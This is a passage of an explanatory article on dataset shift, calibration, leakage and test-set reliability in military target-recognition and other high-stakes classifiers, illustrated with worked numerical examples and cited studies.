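# Dataset shift and data scarcity in high-stakes identification systems: causes and governance

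## What an identification system learns from, and where it is used

An identification system is software that uses sensor data or records to assign an object, a person or a site to a class, such as tank, truck or school. Developers of modern systems usually collect examples, label each with the correct class, and fit a statistical model to them, rather than writing rules by hand. The examples come from particular sensors, places and seasons, but the finished system is then used elsewhere. Dataset shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. It can make a system's error rate in the field much higher than the rate its developers measured.

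A US Air Force test illustrates how large the effect can be. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described it in 2021, and Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on these at "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's confidence in its answers was about 90%. He attributed the poor result to the training data, not the algorithm.

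Simpson gave these figures as round numbers in spoken remarks, with no count of the images behind them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell from the account how much each change contributed. When Air Force Times retold the story in 2026, it described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", though Simpson had been describing a test. The case is still useful because the system performed well on one kind of data and poorly on another, and the user could not tell this from its confidence figure. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cites, traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

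Nobody in Simpson's account was trying to fool the program. A new sensor, season or country is enough to cause ordinary shift. Deliberate deception, in which an opponent alters objects or data to mislead a system, is a separate problem.

### Fitting a classifier to labelled examples

A hypothetical recogniser identifies military vehicles in overhead images taken by a drone. A detection step cuts out a small image around each vehicle, and a classifier labels each cut-out as a tank, a military truck or a civilian vehicle. Real datasets use similar classes. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) divides the vehicles in drone videos into heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and trucks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses 18 finer classes, most of them single models such as the T-72 tank.

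The list of classes limits what can be learned from a correct answer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one vehicle class because it tests how well models trained on civilian images perform on military ones. A model could therefore score perfectly on this task without being able to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

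To a computer, a cut-out is a list of numbers, one or more per pixel. In the simplest classifier, which Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) set out in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the program multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights and adds up the results to get one score per class. A deep network puts many more layers of arithmetic in between but ends in the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores $o_i$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

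$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

Suppose one image gets a score of 2 for tank, 1 for military truck and 0 for civilian vehicle. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class a person labelled as correct. It is 0.41 if the label is tank and 2.41 if the label is civilian vehicle. The training program then calculates how the loss changes as each score increases. For the labelled class, this value is the predicted probability minus 1, and for each other class it is the predicted probability itself. If the label is tank, the three values are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the program adjusts the model's weights to raise the tank score and lower the other two. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

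Training uses only pixels and labels. A person who knows what a missile is can work out roughly how it would look from above, but the fitted weights contain no information about this unless the training examples supplied it. The pixel values in a side view and a top view of the same missile may have very little in common.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

To turn a probability into a report, the recogniser needs a decision threshold. For simplicity, let it group tanks and military trucks together as "military". It then reports a vehicle as military when the probability of that class is above the threshold. A miss is a military vehicle that it fails to report, and a false alarm is a civilian vehicle that it reports as military. Suppose a test on 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, comes out as follows.

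| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as military | 450 | 25 |
| Not reported | 50 | 475 |

The miss rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%. Precision, the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct, is 450 out of 475, or about 95%. For anyone about to act on a report, precision is the figure that matters most, and it has an awkward property. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the formula, in which $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of military and civilian vehicles, TPR is the detection rate (here 90%) and FPR is the false alarm rate:

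$$\text{precision} = \frac{p_1\,\text{TPR}}{p_1\,\text{TPR} + p_0\,\text{FPR}}$$

Precision depends on the scene as well as on the recogniser, because $p_1$ appears in its formula. The 95% holds for a test set in which half the vehicles are military, but few roads have such a high proportion of military vehicles.

Where should the threshold sit? Lowering it catches more military vehicles and raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The textbook's answer is to set it by the costs of the two errors. If correct answers cost nothing, the rule that minimises expected cost reports a military vehicle whenever its probability exceeds

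$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold should be 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.1 if the reverse is true. Somebody has to choose this ratio, because it can't be learned from the images.

The rule also treats the model's probabilities as accurate, which is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that for every $c$, the model should be correct in a fraction $c$ of the cases where its top class has probability $c$. If the recogniser labels ten vehicles with 70% confidence each, about seven of the labels should be correct. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence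 and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

If every answer carried about 90% confidence, which is the simplest reading of Simpson's figures, the missile program had a calibration error of 0.65. Even a commander who required 85% confidence before acting would have accepted every answer, and about three in four would have been wrong.

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. Pavlovic points out that a model has zero calibration error if it always predicts the most common class and gives that class's frequency as its confidence. For example, on a road where 70% of vehicles are civilian, a recogniser that called every vehicle civilian with 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify a military vehicle.

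### Training, test and operational data

All these rates come from counting errors on a set of data, and the choice of data matters a great deal. Developers fit the model to training data. They usually hold back other examples as validation data, which they use to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the threshold. They measure the final error on test data, which they have not used for any of these earlier steps. Operational data are the inputs the system receives in use. These generally arrive without labels, so nobody can directly measure the error rate that users care about most.

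When a fixed classifier is tested on a random sample of fresh examples, the measured error approaches the true error as the sample grows, but halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 10,000 test examples are enough to place the true error within one percentage point of the measured one with 95% confidence, whatever the true error is. Military test sets can be far smaller. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses 289 cut-outs of vehicles from three publicly available videos from Ukraine, alongside its larger collection from public sources. By the same calculation, an error rate measured on 289 examples could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since frames from the same video are likely to show the same vehicles more than once.

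A bigger worry than sample size is that the calculation assumes the test examples come from the same source as the cases the system will be used on. In statistical terms, a joint distribution $P$ of inputs and labels fixes how often each kind of image occurs with each correct label, and training, validation, test and operational data are all assumed to be independent draws from $P$. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the classical method as fitting a model to data from a process, then evaluating it on new data from the same process. Dataset shift occurs when the operational data come from a different distribution $Q$, whether the change is in the images, in how common each class is or in what counts as the correct label. A larger test set from $P$ does not help in that case. Ten thousand more oblique views would have given a more precise estimate of the missile program's accuracy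 on oblique views, but not of its accuracy on other views.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that learning a reliable classifier is impossible without some assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. This is correct, but in practice people usually know something about the relation, and they also choose how to divide their data. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) uses a dataset of 97,375 radar images of civilian vehicles in five scenes, which comes with two official splits. One randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. The other uses two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. The random split measures how well a model does on other images from the same scenes, while the split by scene comes closer to measuring how it would do in a new place.

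The assumption of a single distribution is hard to maintain for weapons. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects in use match the data of its development and testing, and that conflict constantly interferes with this. UNIDIR's announcement of the report quotes him as calling the failure modes of such systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong as a general claim. Anyone who knew that the missile program had learned from oblique views could have predicted trouble with vertical ones, though not the figure of 25%.

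### The systems and the people who act on them

Automatic target recognition, software that classifies military objects in sensor data, is the oldest and best documented use. Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images by combining echoes recorded along the sensor's path. MSTAR, a long-standing public collection of SAR images, covers ten types of vehicle. In its standard test, models are trained on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and tested on 3,203 images taken at 15°. This two-degree change is much smaller than the change in Simpson's test.

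Infrared systems detect heat. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) relies on a 2006 collection of infrared and visible-light imagery of nine vehicles and some human targets, and notes that the collection lacks varied scenes. Drone imagery is easier to obtain, but the datasets are not necessarily large. The one in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) has 1,700 images.

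Other systems look for people. Some only detect that a person is present. Others may try to establish who someone is, or whether they belong to an armed group, and an image is seldom enough for that. *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the campaign group Privacy International, warns of weapons that combine biometric, social-media, commercial and military data to select people as targets. The input then includes records, and the right label may be a matter of judgement.

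Target lists also combine records with sensor data. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies and ranks possible targets. Such systems are decision-support systems, which make recommendations to a person who then decides.

The people who work with these systems differ from case to case. *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (Semafor, 2026) describes a Lockheed Martin test on an F-35 fighter in which the AI's identifications went to the pilot, who usually cannot see the other aircraft and has to rely on sensors to tell friend from foe. *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* (ExecutiveGov) reports that soldiers in an operational unit are helping the US Army adapt its "aided" target recognition for drones. Every Ukrainian drone company that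 spoke to Military Times for the Air Force Times article said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

The protection this gives depends on what the person can check in the time available. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exercise in Morocco in which a person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. An officer there said that the decision took three minutes and that it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that people may be unable to verify targets at this pace (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person with three minutes and a screen may have little information besides the system's label and its confidence.

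Different errors harm different people, and the harm is very unequal. If the vehicle recogniser misses a tank, the tank may fire at the soldiers relying on the recogniser. If it mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, the farmer may die. Misidentifying a whole site can kill many more people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. Air Force Times cites preliminary findings that the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence that did not show the school. When the article appeared, it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in choosing the target, and former officials blamed people and outdated data.

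## The kinds of dataset shift and their effect on error

An unfamiliar viewing angle and an out-of-date record can both make an identification system wrong, but they do so in different ways, and a correction that works for one can make the other worse. Statisticians tell such cases apart by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into parts. Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ its correct label. The training distribution $p(x,y)$ splits in two ways:

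$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In the first version, $p(x)$ is how often each kind of image occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the image. In the second, $p(y)$ is how common each class is, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images within each class. Let $q$ denote the same quantities in the operational data. The type of dataset shift depends on which of these differs between $p$ and $q$.

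### Covariate, prior and concept shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual definitions. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates), $p(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A military example is a vehicle recogniser that learned mostly from oblique views and then works mostly on vertical ones. The correct label for any given image is still the same. A civilian example is a pedestrian detector that learned from daytime photographs and then works at night.

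In prior shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose half the vehicles in the recogniser's training data were military, and it is now used on a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian. Tanks look the same as before but are rarer. Prior shift also occurs when a hospital trains a program on X-rays of patients with suspected pneumonia and then uses it to screen apparently healthy people, as long as the disease looks the same in both groups.

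Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Usually, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. If an army requisitions civilian lorries, the images of those lorries do not change, but many of the correct labels do. A change in who counts as a combatant has the same effect on a system that classifies people. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, give the example of a program that predicts temperature only from past records of place and time and becomes less accurate as the climate changes. Its inputs do not include the change in climate, just as an image of a lorry does not show who now owns it.

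Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both parts of a factorisation change, as rarer and currently impossible to solve. It is doubtful that these cases are rarer for military systems, because a new theatre of war can bring new terrain, a new mix of vehicles and a new sensor at once. In the Air Force missile test, at least three things changed together.

They also add a causal condition that many later authors drop. They allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent, and prior shift only where the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. Because a tank causes its image, a new viewing angle is concept shift on these strict definitions, since it changes what tanks look like but not how many there are. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, restates the taxonomy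 without the causal condition. That version is easier to use for imagery, since a vertical view of a tank has the same correct label wherever it occurs.

Researchers use the terms for dataset shift inconsistently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists label shift, target shift, global drift and several other names for prior shift. Bayram and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which others call dataset shift. One paper in the survey by Moreno-Torres and colleagues defines covariate shift by a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the opposite of the common meaning. The survey's own closing summary gives the wrong condition for prior shift, apparently because of a misprint. Anyone reading a developer's test report should therefore check which quantity the developer assumed to be fixed, rather than rely on the name of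 the shift.

Many shifts begin with the way people collect data. Keeping examples at random causes no shift. If the chance of keeping an example depends only on the input, covariate shift can follow, for instance when a drone crew saves only clear-weather footage. If it depends only on the class, the result can be prior shift, as when a developer photographs 500 vehicles of every type regardless of how common each type is. A choice that depends on both can produce any of the three kinds of shift. The world also changes after collection ends. Moreno-Torres and colleagues cite aerial and satellite imagery from one season and area, which may not match another season or a region with different terrain.

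### Covariate shift in numbers

Suppose the vehicle recogniser is wrong on 4% of oblique views and 40% of vertical ones. Its developers test it on a set in which 90% of the images are oblique. The overall error is

$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 7.6\%$$

A unit then flies the drone directly over its subjects most of the time, so that 90% of the images are vertical:

$$0.1 \times 4\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 36.4\%$$

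The error is almost five times as high, although the model is unchanged and no individual image has become harder. The 7.6% was measured correctly, but on a different mixture of images from the unit's.

If a developer publishes the two error rates separately, each user can calculate the overall rate for their own mixture of views, which they can't do from the average alone. But the separate rates help only if the vertical views in the test resemble those in the field. Vertical views can vary in altitude, season and background, and the error rate may vary with each.

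Covariate shift does not increase error if a model is equally accurate on all its inputs. If the recogniser had 4% error on both views, it would have 4% error on any mixture of them. Bayram and colleagues note that monitoring only the distribution of the data can cause false alarms, because some changes in the data do not affect accuracy.

### Prior shift in numbers

Suppose the recogniser detects 95% of military vehicles and reports 5% of civilian vehicles as military. If half the vehicles are military, its precision is 95%. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, 10,000 vehicles include 100 military ones, and the recogniser reports 95 of them. It also reports 5% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as military, which makes 495 false alarms. Its precision falls to 95 out of 590, or about 16%, so roughly five reports in six are wrong.

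The recogniser misclassifies 5% of each class, so its overall error rate is 5% in both places, whatever the mix of classes. A test report that gave only accuracy would show no change.

Prior shift also spoils the confidence figures. González and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples with different class frequencies. If the new frequencies are known, the repair is simple. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives the standard formula, which rescales each class's probability by how much more or less common the class has become:

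$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \frac{q(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y' \mid x)}$$

If the recogniser, calibrated on the half-and-half data, labels an image from the new road as military with 95% confidence, the chance that the image really shows a military vehicle is about 16%. A commander who wanted to act only on reports with a true probability of at least 90% would have to require an uncorrected confidence of about 99.9%. Few test sets are large enough to show whether a model's confidence is accurate at that level.

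Where do the new frequencies come from? Simply counting the reports would put the military share at 590 in 10,000, or 5.9%, nearly six times too high. A better method uses the known error rates. If $r$ is the share of vehicles reported as military, then

$$q(\text{military}) = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.059 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

This calculation gives the right answer without any labels from the field, but only if the error rates stay the same. If the false alarm rate had risen from 5% to 5.9% and the road had no military vehicles, the calculation would still put their share at 1%. González and colleagues tested six methods for estimating class frequencies under several kinds of simulated shift. Many methods that worked under prior shift failed under other kinds, and none worked under all of them.

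### Importance weighting and its price

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate the error in use from their existing test data by counting some images more heavily than others. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 if the model is wrong on an example and 0 if it is right. Because $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$, the expected error in use is

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)$$

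The right-hand side is an average over the original data in which each example has weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. In the two-view example, an oblique image gets a weight of $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ and a vertical image gets $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The weighted error on the original test set is $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 9 \times 40\% = 36.4\%$, which matches the error on the new data. Under prior shift, the same argument works with $q(y)/p(y)$ as the weight. Developers can also put the weights into the training loss, so that training emphasizes the cases that will be most common in use.

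Moreno-Torres and colleagues show that when the collectors caused the shift, each weight is the inverse of the probability that the collectors kept an image of that kind. If the collectors kept only one foggy image in ten, each foggy image they kept counts as ten.

Weighting costs precision in the statistical sense. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same certainty:

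$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A test set of 1,000 images contains 900 oblique ones with weight 1/9 and 100 vertical ones with weight 9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123. The calculation that gave an uncertainty of one percentage point for 10,000 examples gives about three points for 1,000 images and about nine for 123. The uncertainty is larger after weighting because the 100 vertical images now have 90% of the total weight.

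With real images nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$, so the weights are estimates too. A common approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish training images from operational ones and convert its probabilities into weights. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that this classifier must be well calibrated, that many algorithms aren't, and that correcting with a poor one can be worse than not correcting at all.

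Weighting fails completely where the training data have no coverage. If the test set contains no vertical images, $p(x)$ is zero for every vertical view, and calculating the weight would require division by zero. The oblique images still contribute 0.4 percentage points to the error in use. The other 90% of the mixture could have any error from 0 to 100%, so the overall error could be anywhere from 0.4% to 90.4%. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) include coverage in their covariate shift assumption, which requires that every input that can occur in use also be possible in training.

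Reweighting can be unreliable even when the formal condition holds. Suppose that one of 1,000 test images is vertical. That image gets a weight of 900 and the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the developers would in effect be judging the system on a single picture. If the missile program's developers had few or no overhead images, as Simpson's explanation suggests, they could not have discovered the problem by reweighting their oblique ones.

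### A bound on the error in use

Can anything be guaranteed without assuming a particular kind of shift? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for two-class problems. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the operational one, $H$ the set of classifiers that the developers could have ended up with, and $h$ any member of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

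$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left side is the error in use, and $\varepsilon_P(h)$ is the error on data like the training data, which an ordinary test estimates.

The term $\hat{d}_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the training and operational inputs differ in the way classifiers in $H$ classify them. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the operational inputs. The term is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs, and it can be computed without labels. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training a program to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The worse the program does, the smaller the divergence.

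The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating this divergence from samples of $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each source. It shrinks as $m'$ increases and grows with $d$, the VC dimension of $H$, which measures how flexible its classifiers are.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on training and operational data that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. Concept shift makes $\lambda$ large. If a lorry is civilian in the training data and an identical-looking one is military in the operational data, no classifier can get both right. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled operational data, which developers usually lack.

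The bound follows from combining three inequalities involving $h$ and the best joint classifier, $h^*$. In use, the error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in use exceeds the rate in training by at most half the divergence. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates.

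The bound is a poor estimate of the actual error. In the two-view example, if classifiers in $H$ can separate oblique from vertical views, half the divergence is 0.8, the change in the share of vertical images. The bound is then at least 87.6%, while the true error is 36.4%. The sampling term alone can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. It is about 1.6 for a very simple set of classifiers with $d = 10$, 1,000 inputs from each source and 95% confidence. The bound is useful for showing which quantities matter. A low test error is reassuring only if the two datasets have similar inputs and one rule fits both.

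*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can guarantee low error from a small divergence alone or a small $\lambda$ alone, even under covariate shift. One of its examples uses points evenly spaced along a line. The odd-numbered points are the training data and all belong to class 0, while the even-numbered points are the operational data and all belong to class 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds. The two sets cover the line in almost the same way, so the divergence is tiny for classifiers that cut the line at a threshold. Yet a classifier that is perfect in training can be wrong on nearly every operational point.

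Real images pose less of a problem than this example, since similar pictures usually deserve similar labels. But the example shows a weakness in the covariate shift assumption. Exactly the same image almost never occurs in both datasets, so the data alone can't confirm that its label has stayed the same.

The same paper gives two cases in which weighting has opposite effects, although the developers see the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled operational data in both. Suppose the input is one measurement between 0 and 1. In training, all values are equally common, and the correct label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The classifier can only answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold in training is 0.7, which gets only the values above 0.9 wrong. In use, every value lies above 0.9. If the correct label there is still 1, the unweighted classifier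 is always wrong, and weighting moves the threshold up and brings the error close to zero. If the label there has changed to 0, the unweighted classifier is always right, and weighting makes it almost always wrong.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled operational data directly reveal only $q(x)$. Statistical tests can detect that $q(x)$ differs from $p(x)$, but they cannot identify the correct labels for the new data, on which the error in use depends. Garg and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in use can be calculated from labelled training data and unlabelled operational data if and only if these data and the assumed kind of shift are consistent with only one $q(y \mid x)$.

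On the road with 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser reported 590 as military, compared with half in its test. If those yes-or-no reports are the only data, the estimated share of military vehicles depends on which kind of shift is assumed. Under prior shift, 1% of the vehicles are military. Under covariate shift, with the report itself as the input, 95% of the vehicles reported as military are military, as are 5% of the others, the same rates as in the test. About 10% of all the vehicles are then military. The table adds a third explanation, a mixture of the two kinds of shift.

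| Explanation of the 590 reports | Military share | Detection rate | Precision | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | 1% | 95% | 16% | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 10% | 54% | 95% | 5% |
| A mixture of both | 30% | 20% | 99% | 24% |

All three fit the reports perfectly. A commander who assumed the second when the first was true would trust reports that are wrong five times out of six.

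The third row is a case of factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio between the operational and training distributions is a product of one function of the input and one function of the label:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = g(x)\,b(y)$$

If $b$ is constant, this is covariate shift, and if $g$ is constant, it is prior shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that every shift of this form amounts to a prior shift followed by a covariate shift. Its inventors hoped to estimate such a shift from unlabelled data and so avoid choosing between the two assumptions. Tasche's earlier paper shows that this fails because, with two classes and no input that determines its class with certainty, any military share between 0 and 100% is compatible with the same unlabelled data. The 30% in the table is therefore arbitrary, and 3% or 60% would have fitted the data just as well.

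Stronger assumptions make the answer unique. Assuming pure covariate shift with full coverage is enough, because $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Assuming pure prior shift is also enough if the classes look different enough to separate their contributions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies *sparse joint shift*, in which the labels and a few features can change together, but the other features must keep the same distribution given the labels and those few features. The other features must also be linearly independent, which roughly means that no case looks like a blend of the others. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the same function of the input rescale every class's distribution. It requires that the classes be linearly independent, that the function come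 from a restricted set, and that every training class appear in the operational data. The last condition fails if, for example, a system trained on tanks is used on a road with none.

None of these assumptions can be verified from the unlabelled data, so they need some other justification. One proposal, which Tasche takes from the machine-learning researcher Amos Storkey, is to assume covariate shift where the inputs cause the class and prior shift where the class causes the inputs. For vehicle images, this rule would always favour prior shift, which would be wrong whenever the drone changed its angle. Knowledge of the mission is a better guide. For example, a unit that has kept its sensor, altitude and season but moved to a quieter road has good reason to suspect prior shift.

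In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche shows that covariate shift can stop holding when the inputs are reduced to a simpler summary, such as a yes-or-no report, whereas prior shift still holds. An analyst who has only the system's reports can therefore use the prior shift correction if prior shift holds for the images, but cannot assume that covariate shift in the images carries over to the reports.

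A few labels from the field would help identify the kind of shift. If analysts checked 50 of the 590 reported vehicles at random, they would expect to find about 8 military ones under prior shift and 47 or 48 under covariate shift. To distinguish covariate shift from the mixture, they would also have to check unreported vehicles, of which about 5% would be military under covariate shift and 26% under the mixture.

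## Why a good test score can hide the problem

Before deployment, developers rarely have labelled data from the field, so they judge a system by its score on test data they collected themselves. A high score can mislead them if the test images closely resemble the training images, or if the model relies on a feature that is useful only in the collected data. Models with equal scores may also perform very differently elsewhere. The model's confidence often stays high too, so developers can't rely on it to reveal the problem.

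### Test images that resemble the training images

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, took brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and gave each person a random label of "patient" or "healthy". No program can predict such labels for a new person better than chance. But each scan is a stack of flat images, or slices, and slices of one brain look much alike. When the researchers divided the slices at random between training and test data, their three models classified 94–96% of the test slices correctly. When they put all of a person's slices in either the training or the test data, the models classified only 49–53% correctly.

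In effect, the models matched each test slice to training slices of the same head and repeated the label. This is leakage, in which training uses information that will not be available when the model is deployed. With the true labels, the three models reached 66–69% accuracy when the data was split by person and 94–99% when it was split by slice. On subsets of 34 people, they reached 54–57% and about 99%. Leakage is therefore especially misleading for small datasets, which are common in military work. The same problem can arise when frames from one drone video appear in both the training and test sets.

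*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, includes a measure of the problem. Its makers reduce each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and group it with a central image if the two fingerprints differ in at most 6 bits. The leakage rate $L$ is the share of test images that have a group mate in the training data. It is 75% if they split the images at random and zero if they keep each group together. The effect on the score also depends on how much better the model does on leaked images than on clean ones:

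$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{clean accuracy} = L\,(a_{\text{leaked}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a model gets 98% of leaked images right and 70% of clean ones. Leakage adds 21 percentage points to its score if 75% of the test images are leaked, but only 1.6 points if 5.8% are.

Real cases cover much of this range. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), classifiers that sort malicious software using pictures of its code got 94.1–100% of leaked images right on every dataset. By contrast, *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports copies of 5.8% of a collection's test images in its training data, but leaving them out lowered accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.1%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) puts the share of copied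 test images at about 8% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which is too little to explain most of the accuracy models lost on new images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) gives 3.3% for the same set, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a copy.

Copies are hard to remove completely. In February 2026 the curator of a popular collection of brain tumour scans released a new version, supposedly free of duplicates. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, searched it for mirrored and rotated copies as well as plain ones. They found that 79% of the 1,600 test images had a copy in the training data, and only 87 shared neither a copy nor a known patient with it. In an earlier test, the team had only avoided splitting plain duplicates between the training and test data. When they also avoided splitting mirrored copies and scans from the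 same patient, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points.

Even a test set that contains no copies of the training data measures performance on only one collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original method, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid labellers the same instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original set to 72.2% on the new one, ImageNetV2. Because the new set has 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

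A decade of tuning on the old test set does not seem to explain the lower scores on the new one. If it did, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones tended to lose slightly less. The researchers could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. A minor difference in how people select images can apparently lower a model's score by ten points.

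### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the collected data but not in the wider world. Training favours such a feature whenever it lowers the loss, and the feature also raises the test score if the test data come from the same collection.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented an example using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images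 from Indiana.

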